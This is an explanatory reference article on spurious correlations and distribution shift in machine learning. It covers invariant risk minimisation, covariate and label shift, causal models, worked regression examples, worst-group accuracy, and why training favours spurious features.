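# Spurious correlations, distribution shift and causal invariance in machine learning

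## What are spurious correlations and distribution shift?

A machine-learning model that predicts a label from data, such as the animal in a photograph or the disease in a patient, relies on regularities that connect inputs to labels in its training examples. A spurious correlation is, roughly, a regularity that holds only under the conditions in which people collected those examples. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives in use. A model that relies on a spurious correlation may lose no accuracy until the distribution shifts.

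Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture, and most pictures of camels show desert. A neural network trained on such pictures can reach a low error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

That case is a thought experiment, but there are real ones in medicine. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues examined networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heat maps of network activity highlighted a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the field of view. The token has no bearing on the state of a patient's lungs, but technicians at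 different hospitals put it in slightly different positions, so its position helped predict how common pneumonia was among the patients.

### Environments, risk and ordinary training

An *environment* is a setting, such as a hospital, a country, a camera or a year, whose data follow one distribution. Many authors call it a domain. Let $X^e$ stand for the inputs and $Y^e$ for the label in environment $e$, let $f$ be the model, and let the loss $\ell$ measure how wrong a prediction is. The *risk* of the model in that environment is its expected loss:

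$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$$

The expectation is over a whole population, but developers only have a sample of it. They therefore look for a model that makes the average loss over the training examples small. This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model. Its justification assumes that the training examples and the later data are independent draws from the same distribution.

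The usual test of a trained model rests on the same assumption. Developers shuffle their data, set part of it aside and measure accuracy on that part, where the cows again stand mostly on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits collected from different writers under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers, but this threw away the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

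Keeping data from different environments separate preserves information about how correlations vary between them. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference suggests that it may be even weaker elsewhere.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces many of these correlations to selection bias. Several rules may fit a small dataset equally well, some combinations of features may be over-represented, and random noise in the sample can look like a pattern. A textbook chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used samples from university students as its healthy group. A classifier could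 have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, but it would have had little use in a clinic, where the healthy and the sick are similar in age.

### Kinds of distribution shift

No method can handle every possible change in the distribution. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. Suppose the pictures stay the same but every label flips, so that cats are now labeled as dogs and vice versa. Nothing in the pictures would reveal the change. Useful work on distribution shift therefore starts from an assumption about what stays fixed.

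Here $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ is the new one. The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses these two factorizations to tabulate the common kinds of shift.

In *covariate shift*, the input distribution changes from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, but the rule from input to label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. An example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that now receives cartoons of them. The standard correction gives each training example the weight $q(x)/p(x)$, so that examples typical of the new environment count for more. Developers can estimate these weights from unlabeled inputs from the new environment. The correction fails when the new environment contains inputs that had zero probability in training, because their weights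 would be infinite.

In *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so the new distribution is $q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it starts flagging 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but it is more common, so a patient with a given symptom is more likely to have it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient who coughs has about a 0.9% chance of having it. If 5% have it, the chance is about 32%. A classifier that still assumes the old base rate will underestimate the probability of disease.

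Developers can correct for this too, by estimating how often each label occurs in the new environment. They first use labelled training data to measure how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. These rates carry over to the new environment because each label still produces the same distribution of inputs. Developers then record how often the classifier gives each answer on new, unlabelled data, and solve a set of linear equations for the new label frequencies. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true frequencies if every label in the new environment also occurred in training and the matrix of error rates is invertible.

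The relation between a feature and the label can also change. In the simplest case, *concept shift*, the meaning of the label changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of names for soft drinks, which differ from one part of the United States to another. With spurious features, only some of the relations change. The background of a photograph stops indicating the animal, while the animal's shape indicates it as well as before. This kind of change causes the failures in the cow and X-ray cases, and neither correction above is designed for it. Both assume that some part of the old relation between inputs and labels still holds. Unlabelled images from a new hospital cannot show whether it does, because they show where the token lies but not how its position relates to disease.

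Which of these kinds a shift belongs to depends on the features considered. Suppose the animal pictures are divided into four *groups*, one for each pairing of an animal with a background. Moving to a new country may change only the proportions of the groups, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* lists as sub-population shift. If the whole picture always determines the animal, the rule from picture to label stays the same, so the shift is also formally a covariate shift. But for a model that uses only the background, the rule from background to label has changed.

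Different types of data also tend to undergo different shifts. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), shifts in computer vision are mostly in the inputs, because people label images consistently. In tabular data about people, where important variables are often missing, the relation between inputs and label is more likely to change.

### Causes, effects and interventions

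To say which relations should still hold when the environment changes, researchers need to describe how the data arise. A *structural causal model* does this with one equation for each variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The direct causes are the variable's *causal parents*, and the equation is its *mechanism*. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

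von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, use a graph with three variables that fits many medical problems. A risk factor such as smoking, $X_C$, contributes to a disease, $Y$, and the disease produces a symptom, $X_E$, for instance a cough:

$$X_C := f_C(D, N_C), \qquad Y := f_Y(X_C, N_Y), \qquad X_E := f_E(Y, N_E)$$

The $N$ terms are noise, and $D$ is the environment, such as the region the patients come from. $D$ appears only in the first equation because regions differ in how much people smoke, while the disease behaves the same way everywhere.

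An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations. Giving every patient a cough suppressant replaces the third equation, so coughing declines but the disease does not. A successful campaign against smoking replaces the first, and the disease also declines because smoking is an input to the second. Both smoking and coughing predict the disease in records from a single hospital, but the strength of the two correlations does not indicate which intervention would reduce the disease.

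A shift between environments is then an intervention that somebody or something has carried out, and the graph shows what it disturbs. If regions differ only in smoking, the probability of disease given both features is

$$P(y \mid x_C, x_E) = \frac{P(y \mid x_C)\,P(x_E \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x_C)\,P(x_E \mid y')}$$

The probability of disease given both smoking and coughing does not depend on the environment, so a model that uses both is valid in every region. A model that uses only the cough may not be, because regions with more smoking have more disease, and the probability that someone with a cough has the disease changes with the base rate, as in the pneumonia example.

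The environment can also affect the symptom. Suppose patients in one region take cough medicine before they see a doctor. Then $P(x_E \mid y)$ differs between regions, and a rule that uses the cough predicts poorly outside the region where it was learned. Predicting from smoking alone still works if smoking has the same effect on the disease in both regions, but not every cause has the same effect everywhere.

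Still, *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that many classifiers solve *anticausal* problems, in which the inputs are effects of the label. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is one example. Lipton and colleagues consider image recognition another, because objects cause the images that a camera records. Following the advice to use only causes of the label would leave these classifiers with no inputs.

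### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or because a third variable affects both of the others. Bell and Wang show that this definition does not fit the concerns of machine learning well. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tides and brightness is spurious in the statistical sense. But the correlation is also stable, so a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well indefinitely.

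Machine-learning researchers rarely use the term "spurious correlation" in a causal sense. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers by how they used the term, placing many in more than one category. In 126 papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it fails to generalise to new data, and in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task. The reason was social or ethical harm in 80 papers and what a human would use in 53. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. The counts depend on the coders' judgement, since many authors never define the term, but the causal sense is too rare for this to be the reason.

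Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word "spurious". They object that recent authors apply it to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it, including features that the label causes. Such features have a real connection to the label, as a cough does to the disease that causes it. Rosenfeld et al. instead write of *invariant* features, whose joint distribution with the label is the same in every environment, and *environmental* features, whose distribution can vary.

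Their objection is sound and is a reason to include instability in the definition. From here on, a *spurious feature* is one that does not cause the label and whose association with the label changes between environments. A *core feature* has a relation to the label that the task is about and that we can expect to persist. Moonlight is not a spurious feature for predicting tides, because its association with them is stable. A cough becomes a spurious feature if regions differ in how they treat coughs. The shape of a cow in a photograph is a core feature, even if it is an effect of the label.

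### Risk in the worst environment

A model that is to work in new environments needs a target other than average loss on the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues use the *out-of-distribution (OOD) risk*, the highest risk that the model incurs in any environment of a chosen set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set includes environments that no one has observed, so developers cannot compute this quantity from their data. They can only reason about it, and the answer depends heavily on what the set contains. A numerical model from the same paper makes the dependence easy to see. It has the cause–label–effect form of the medical example:

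$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression on equal amounts of data from both gives the cause $X_1$ a weight of 1/16 and the effect $X_2$ a weight of 15/16. The large weight on $X_2$ is justified on this data because $X_2$ is the label plus a little noise. The pooled rule has a mean squared error of about 0.94, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$, which uses only the cause, has an error of 15.

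If the set contains only environments with $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20, the pooled rule is far more robust than the causal rule, because its error never exceeds 0.96 while the causal rule's reaches 20. Adding a single environment in which something fixes $X_2$ at one million reverses the ranking. The pooled rule's squared error there is close to 900 billion, while the causal rule's is unchanged.

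Arjovsky and colleagues choose a very wide set, which includes every intervention that keeps the graph free of cycles, leaves the expected value of the label given its parents unchanged, and keeps the label's noise within a finite range. Only the causal rule has a finite OOD risk over this set. Someone who is confident that nothing will tamper with $X_2$ has good reason to prefer a narrower set, because protecting against the wide one would greatly reduce accuracy.

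Bell and Wang point out that if a model had to work under all possible distributions, every correlation would be spurious, because some distribution would break it. The set of distributions to which a model should generalise must therefore be limited, yet they find that researchers rarely specify it. Phrases such as "natural distribution shifts" are too vague, because a correlation may hold in photographs from another city but fail in photographs from another continent.

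## When does relying on a spurious feature cost accuracy?

In the numerical model from the previous section, the rule that used the effect $X_2$ was much better than the causal rule in ordinary environments, but much worse once something fixed $X_2$ at one million. The ranking changes somewhere between those extremes, and the model is simple enough that we can calculate where.

### The best predictor in training

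Take a single training environment and write $s$ for the variance that Arjovsky and colleagues call $\sigma^2$. As before, $Y = X_1 + N_1$ and $X_2 = Y + N_2$, where the core feature $X_1$ and the noise $N_1$ have variance $s$, $N_2$ has variance 1, and all three are independent. A linear predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ then misses the label by

$$Y - w_1X_1 - w_2X_2 = (1 - w_1 - w_2)X_1 + (1 - w_2)N_1 - w_2N_2$$

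The three terms are independent, so the mean squared error is the sum of their variances. The first term vanishes if the weights add up to one, which leaves an error of $s(1-w_2)^2 + w_2^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_2$ to zero gives the best weights and the error they achieve:

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{s}{s+1}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{s}{s+1}$$

Arjovsky and colleagues give the weights. The errors and thresholds in this example are this reference's own calculation.

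With $s = 10$, the weights are 1/11 on $X_1$ and 10/11 on $X_2$, and the error is about 0.91. A predictor that uses only $X_1$ misses by $N_1$, so its error is 10, eleven times as large. As in the pooled regression, $X_2$ gets most of the weight because it tracks the label more closely, and the fact that $X_2$ is an effect of the label makes no difference to this calculation.

### How far the link has to move

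Now let the predictor keep its weights and move to an environment where $X_2 = cY + N_2$. The training environment had $c = 1$. The error becomes

$$E(c) = s\,w_2^2(1-c)^2 + s(1-w_2c)^2 + w_2^2$$

which for $s = 10$ equals $(2000c^2 - 4200c + 2310)/121$. The predictor that uses only $X_1$ still has an error of 10, because neither $X_1$ nor the mechanism of $Y$ has changed.

| Value of $c$ in the new environment | Error of the predictor that uses both features |
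|---|---|
| 2 | 15.8 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 0 (no link) | 19.1 |
| −1 (link reversed) | 70.3 |

Reversing the link multiplies the error by 77, but after a moderate weakening $X_2$ can still be useful. Setting $E(c) = 10$ gives $20c^2 - 42c + 11 = 0$, with solutions $c \approx 0.31$ and $c \approx 1.79$. Between those values, using $X_2$ gives a lower error than ignoring it, so the spurious feature would still help if the slope of the link fell by two thirds. Above 1.79, using $X_2$ is worse than ignoring it, even though it carries a clearer signal about the label, because the old weight makes the predictions overshoot.

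The link can also get noisier while its slope stays at 1. If the variance of $N_2$ rises from 1 to $v$, the error is $(10 + 100v)/121$, and it reaches 10 only at $v = 12$. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition that corresponds to these two kinds of change. Under this condition, a test environment is informative about reliance on non-causal features if their correlation with the label is reversed there or has a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio.

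A reversed feature is still informative, and the extra error comes from applying the old weight to it. Refitting the regression in the environment with $c = -1$ would give $X_2$ a weight of −10/11 and bring the error back down to 0.91. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes the same pattern in clinical data with artificial correlations. When the correlation was extreme, ordinarily trained models relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it was flipped. A comparison model that had learned the flipped correlation scored very well, but it would have done just as badly on data with the original correlation.

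Some definitions of a spurious feature cover only part of this range. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires the feature to add information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. This is the case $c = 0$ in the regression example, where the error is 19.1. The definition excludes the reversed link, which does far more harm, and the partial weakening that does too little harm to justify dropping the feature.

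### How much weight the feature received

A given change in the link increases the error more if the predictor gave the feature more weight. Suppose a developer halves the weight on $X_2$ to 5/11 and puts the remaining 6/11 on $X_1$. The training error rises from 0.91 to 3.2, but the error under a reversed link falls from 70 to 30. The range in which the predictor beats $X_1$ alone also widens, to values of $c$ between about 0.18 and 3.0. The higher training error is worth accepting only if large changes in the link are likely enough.

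The optimal predictor's weight on the spurious feature $X_2$ depends on how much of the label the core feature $X_1$ leaves unexplained. If $s$ is 0.1 instead of 10, $X_1$ nearly determines the label and $X_2$ gets a weight of only 1/11. Reversing the link then raises the error from 0.09 to 0.13, not much worse than the 0.10 of $X_1$ alone. In neural networks, however, gradient descent can favour a spurious feature even when the core feature suffices.

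The loss of accuracy also depends on how often the spurious feature appears with the class in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to some of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained the same network on versions with different fractions of patched dogs. As the fraction rose, the network became less accurate on ships with the patch and on dogs without it.

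Arjovsky and colleagues built a harsher test, Colored MNIST, from images of handwritten digits. They labelled each digit by whether it was below five, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment.

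Here too there is a break-even point, at 75% agreement between colour and label. Above that, a rule that uses only colour beats a rule based on shape. The colour rule would be right on 85% of the training images if the two environments are the same size, and it would still be the better choice in a new environment with 78% agreement.

### Features that stand in for a missing cause

The regression example has one simplification that favours the causal predictor, which is that the only cause of the label is among the inputs. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study a label with two causes, one of which nobody has measured:

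$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

The predictor can use $C_2$ and $X$ but not $C_1$. Before any shift, $C_1$, $C_2$ and the noise terms all have variance 1. $X$ does not affect the label, but it contains information about the missing cause $C_1$, so adding $X$ to a predictor that uses only $C_2$ lowers the squared error from 2 to 1.5.

Let $\beta$ be the weight that training gave to $X$, and $m$ the distance that the mean of $C_1$ has moved since training. Provided the variance of $C_1$ stays at 1, Zuo and Wang show that leaving $X$ out is better exactly when

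$$\mathrm{Var}(X) - \mathrm{Var}(C_2) > \frac{2 + (2-\beta)m^2}{\beta}$$

Extra noise in $X$ increases the left side and can eventually make the feature harmful. If training involved no shifts, so that $\beta = 1/2$, this happens once the variance of $\varepsilon_X$ exceeds 3. Extra variation in $C_2$ makes no difference because it adds the same amount to both variances. A shift in the unmeasured cause $C_1$ increases the right side, which makes $X$ more worth keeping, because $X$ shifts with $C_1$ while the predictor that uses only the observed cause does not respond to the change.

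Whether to drop an unstable feature therefore depends on which part of the system will change. Some methods deliberately keep such features for this reason.

### Why a held-out sample gives no warning

Developers who hold out part of their training data would measure an error of about 0.91 for the predictor that uses both features. This is the correct error for an environment with $c = 1$, and a larger held-out set would only estimate it more precisely. Developers cannot determine from those data alone whether the next environment will have $c = 1$ or $c = -1$, because data collected where $c = 1$ look the same in either case.

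Validation can also make matters worse, because developers use it to choose between models. In the example, they will always select the predictor that depends on $X_2$. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports real datasets on which models with better accuracy in the training distribution have worse accuracy outside it, and attributes the pattern to features whose relation to the label becomes misleading. On such data, the model with the best validation score will do badly elsewhere.

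A corpus for detecting fake news provides a more recent case. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular dataset in which all 21,417 genuine articles come from one news agency and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising the agency's house style. Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, and a linear classifier based on word frequencies still reached an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier flags, and its maximum is 1.)

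Verma then trained on some topics and tested on others. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics. On the new topics it scored 0.689, after an adjustment for the different proportion of fake articles. Without this adjustment, the linear classifier's score fell from 0.99 to 0.81 on the new topics. With the proportion of fake articles held constant, it was 0.94, so most of the drop came from label shift and a badly placed decision threshold.

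The linear classifier lost almost no accuracy when Verma tested it on articles from a different period. The genuine articles still came from the same agency, so the link between style and label had probably not changed. Testing in a new environment exposes reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature's link to the target differs enough there. In the regression example, the predictor that uses $X_2$ would still do better in a test environment with $c = 0.5$.

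Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading datasets for testing generalisation have this defect. On most of the datasets they audited, models that were more accurate in the training distribution were also more accurate outside it, as one would expect if the spurious correlations had not shifted enough to reduce accuracy. For question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found cases in which scores on other datasets were largely independent of how much a model relied on known spurious features. If two datasets share a shortcut, a model that exploits it will appear to generalise.

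### How averages hide the failure

In classification, the training distribution often contains examples that break a spurious link, but only in small numbers. Average accuracy weights the accuracy on each group by that group's share of the data, so a model that misclassifies every member of a group making up 1% of the data loses only one percentage point of average accuracy.

In a hypothetical dataset, 95% of bird photographs show the bird against its usual background. A model that relies on the background classifies 98% of those photographs correctly and 55% of the rest, for an average accuracy of 95.9%. A model that ignores the background classifies 90% of both kinds correctly, so it is less accurate on average. If unusual backgrounds make up half of the photographs in a new environment, the first model's accuracy falls to 76.5%, although its accuracy on each kind of photograph is unchanged.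 It becomes less accurate than the second model once unusual backgrounds make up more than about 19% of the photographs.

The figures for the weak group are realistic. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% before any correction on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. That is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes.

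Reporting accuracy by group fixes this only if someone has identified the groups and each contains enough examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores considerably overestimated test performance and sometimes pointed to the wrong settings. With only two minority examples, a long search over settings may select a model that classifies both correctly by luck. A model that guesses has a one in four chance of getting both right, and if ten such models guess independently, the chance that at least one does so is 94%.

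An average over a new environment can mislead in the same way. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to recognise abnormal chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Models that were more accurate on the familiar collections were also more accurate on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the new collection for images on which this pattern reversed, and found a subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

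The researchers tested the subset on models that had not been used to select it, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, which suggests that the search did not find the reversed pattern by chance. The 77% describes how the ranking of the models changes on those images, not the share of patients who get a wrong diagnosis because of spurious features. A model can drop in the ranking and still classify most of the images correctly.

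## Why does training favour a spurious feature over a reliable one?

In the regression example, the spurious feature received a large weight because the core feature left much of the label unexplained. That explanation does not apply to the cow on the beach, because an animal's shape is enough to tell whether it is a cow. A network could classify every training picture correctly from shape alone, but networks often still use the background.

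Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied this question using tasks that exclude the obvious explanations. In these tasks, the core features fully determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment, and a linear boundary separates the classes. The spurious feature is a single number that takes one of two values in training.

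In one task, Nagarajan and colleagues split the MNIST digits into two classes, those below five and the rest. They converted each image into 50,000 fixed random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly, and added a number, +100 or −100, to stand in for the background. In the test data this number never matched the label. The more often it had matched in training, the lower the classifier's test accuracy. They trace such failures to two properties of the training data, *geometric skew* and *statistical skew*.

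### Geometric skew

A linear classifier computes a score, the weighted sum of the features, and predicts the class from its sign. If the training data are separable, many choices of weights classify every example correctly. The *max-margin* classifier is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, among all weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, it has those with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the usual loss for classification, converges to the direction of this classifier.

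A preference for small weights can lead a classifier to use the background. Suppose each picture has a shape score $x$, positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background score of +2 for grass and −2 for sand. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. These two groups contain so many pictures that some of the animals are hard to make out, and the hardest cows and camels have shape scores of 1 and −1. The few cows on sand and camels on grass are all clear, with shape scores of 5 and −5.

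A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 1 to give the hardest pictures a score of 1, so its squared norm is 1. With weight $w$ on shape and $v$ on background, the conditions for the cows are

$$w + 2v \ge 1 \quad \text{(on grass)}, \qquad 5w - 2v \ge 1 \quad \text{(on sand)}$$

and the camels give the same two conditions. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w = v = 1/3$, with a squared norm of only 2/9. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background, although shape alone would have been enough. In a new environment it gives a cow on sand with a shape score of 1 a total of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and labels it a camel.

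Hard exceptions in the training data would have prevented this. A cow on sand with a shape score of 1 adds the condition $w - 2v \ge 1$. Together with the first condition, this requires $w \ge 1$, so the best solution is $w = 1$ and $v = 0$. One such cow is enough, and adding more like it would not change the solution, because the margin does not depend on how often an example occurs.

A small group, however, is less likely to contain hard cases. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the norm that a classifier needs to separate the data by core features alone, and found that it grows with the number of examples in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they observed the growth and did not prove it. Because the norm grows this way, fitting only the exceptions to the spurious feature by their core features requires a much smaller norm than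 fitting the whole dataset that way. The solution with the smaller norm therefore fits the majority with the spurious feature and the exceptions with the core features.

Let $r$ be the norm needed for the exceptions divided by the norm needed for all the data, both using core features only. For a spurious feature with values ±1, the researchers prove that its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies, apart from small correction terms,

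$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If exceptions are very rare, $r$ is close to 0 and the weight is at least about 1. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's score by about 2, so an example that had a score of 1 is misclassified. If the two groups need similar norms, $r$ is close to 1 and the weight must be close to 0. The bounds are loose for values of $r$ in between, and the lower one is uninformative once $r$ exceeds 1/4.

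The researchers also tested the effect on a linear classifier that predicts obesity from a table of people's habits and measurements. When trained on the original data, the classifier barely used whether people travelled by public transport, and it got every test case right. The researchers then drew a biased training set in which this feature agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The classifier trained on this set was right on 99.5% of the test cases that fitted the pattern but on only 57.2% of those that did not.

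The evidence for deep networks is indirect. They have no exact counterpart to the norm of a max-margin classifier, so Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far a network's weights moved from their starting values during training. With a fixed learning rate, this distance also grew with the number of examples. They then added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 images, matching the colour to the class in half of the training set. The accuracy of a ResNet, a standard type of image network, dropped by at least about 10% when the match changed. Both results agree with the geometric account, but the theorem does not cover deep networks.

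### Statistical skew

Copying the majority examples does not move the max-margin boundary, but it does affect gradient descent, which nobody runs forever. Take the simplest dataset without geometric skew, in which shape $x$ equals the label, +1 or −1, and a background $b$ of +1 or −1 agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples. The max-margin classifier ignores the background for any $p$ below 1. With the score $wx + vb$ and an exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss, training minimises

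$$L = p\,e^{-(w+v)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w-v)}$$

Both weights start at zero, where every example has the same loss. All examples push the shape weight $w$ upwards, so it starts growing at rate 1. Examples whose background agrees with the label, a fraction $p$ of the data, push the background weight $v$ upwards, and the rest push it downwards, so it starts growing at rate $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. With 90% agreement, $v$ at first grows 80% as fast as $w$.

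As the majority examples come to be on the correct side by a wide margin, their push weakens until the minority's push nearly balances it. Under gradient descent in very small steps, the weights after training time $t$ are exactly

$$w + v = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w - v = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$$

It follows that $v$ rises towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and never falls, while $w$ keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of $t$. The classifier never unlearns the background. Its influence fades only because the weight on shape outgrows it, and this takes extremely long:

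| Training time $t$ | Background weight as a share of shape weight ($p = 0.9$) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 |

Training a thousand times longer, from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, only halves the ratio. The classifier gets every training example right throughout, but it misclassifies a new animal against the wrong background if the shape score is low enough (below 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$) or if the background signal is stronger than in training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio shrinks at the same logarithmic pace in all their easy tasks without geometric skew, and that it shrinks more slowly when agreement in training is higher.

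One experiment isolated statistical skew in neural networks by using two copies of 30,000 MNIST images. An added image channel agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. A control network trained on all 60,000 images. A second network trained on the same images, but with the agreeing ones duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000. The duplicates introduced no geometric skew because they only repeated existing images. Yet the second network lost more accuracy than the control when the channel's strength and its relation to the label changed.

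They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 distinct pictures and ten line patterns, one for each class. The control set paired every picture with every pattern, for 50,000 images, and a larger set added duplicates to reach 455,000. The ResNet trained on the larger set again relied more on the lines. The control network was not fully robust either, although its data had neither kind of skew, and the researchers suspect further causes specific to how neural networks learn.

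Copying the minority examples until the groups are equal in size removes statistical skew, but it leaves geometric skew in place because the set of distinct examples stays the same.

### The order in which networks learn features

In these tasks the core feature was as easy to use as the spurious one. In photographs the core feature is often harder to use, since the outline of a cow is more complex than a patch of green. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) had already focused on this difference. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to rely on simpler patterns when more complex ones predict the label equally well. Ye and colleagues note that this bias also leaves a small margin, so minor changes to the input can alter the prediction.

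A proof for a network that learns its own features came only recently, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026). Each input is made of many switches, each set to +1 or −1. The label is always positive when the first two switches differ and negative when they match, a rule known as XOR. Neither of these switches on its own carries any information about the label. A third switch agrees with the label in most examples, so a linear rule can use it directly. The network has two layers and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one random batch of examples at a time.

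At the start, the weights on both features grow exponentially, but the spurious weight also gets a constant push from its direct correlation with the label. The corresponding push on the XOR feature's weight is smaller by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of switches. The spurious feature therefore soon determines nearly every prediction. The network then classifies the majority examples with confidence, so their contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially. The XOR feature's weight stays small because it needed that gradient to grow.

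LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This holds even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR if the third switch were uninformative. The proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of switches grows.

With a fixed minority share the outcome can be different, though here the evidence consists of simulations and an idealised calculation for one neuron. In simulations with 100 switches, a large enough minority let several neurons pick up the XOR rule after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the spurious feature. In the idealised calculation, the XOR feature eventually overtakes the spurious one, and at a minority share of $\lambda$ it grows at the rate

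$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.40 for a minority of 10% and 0.09 for a minority of 1%, so making the minority ten times smaller slows learning of the core feature about fourfold.

These results support the simplicity account and add a mechanism to it, since the spurious feature grows first and also holds back the core feature. The two features grow together, and the spurious one remains after the core one has appeared, much as $v$ never fell in the linear example. This is evidence against the view that a network learns the spurious feature and later replaces it. Methods that retrain only the last layer need the network to have learned the core feature, which the theorem rules out when exceptions are rare enough.

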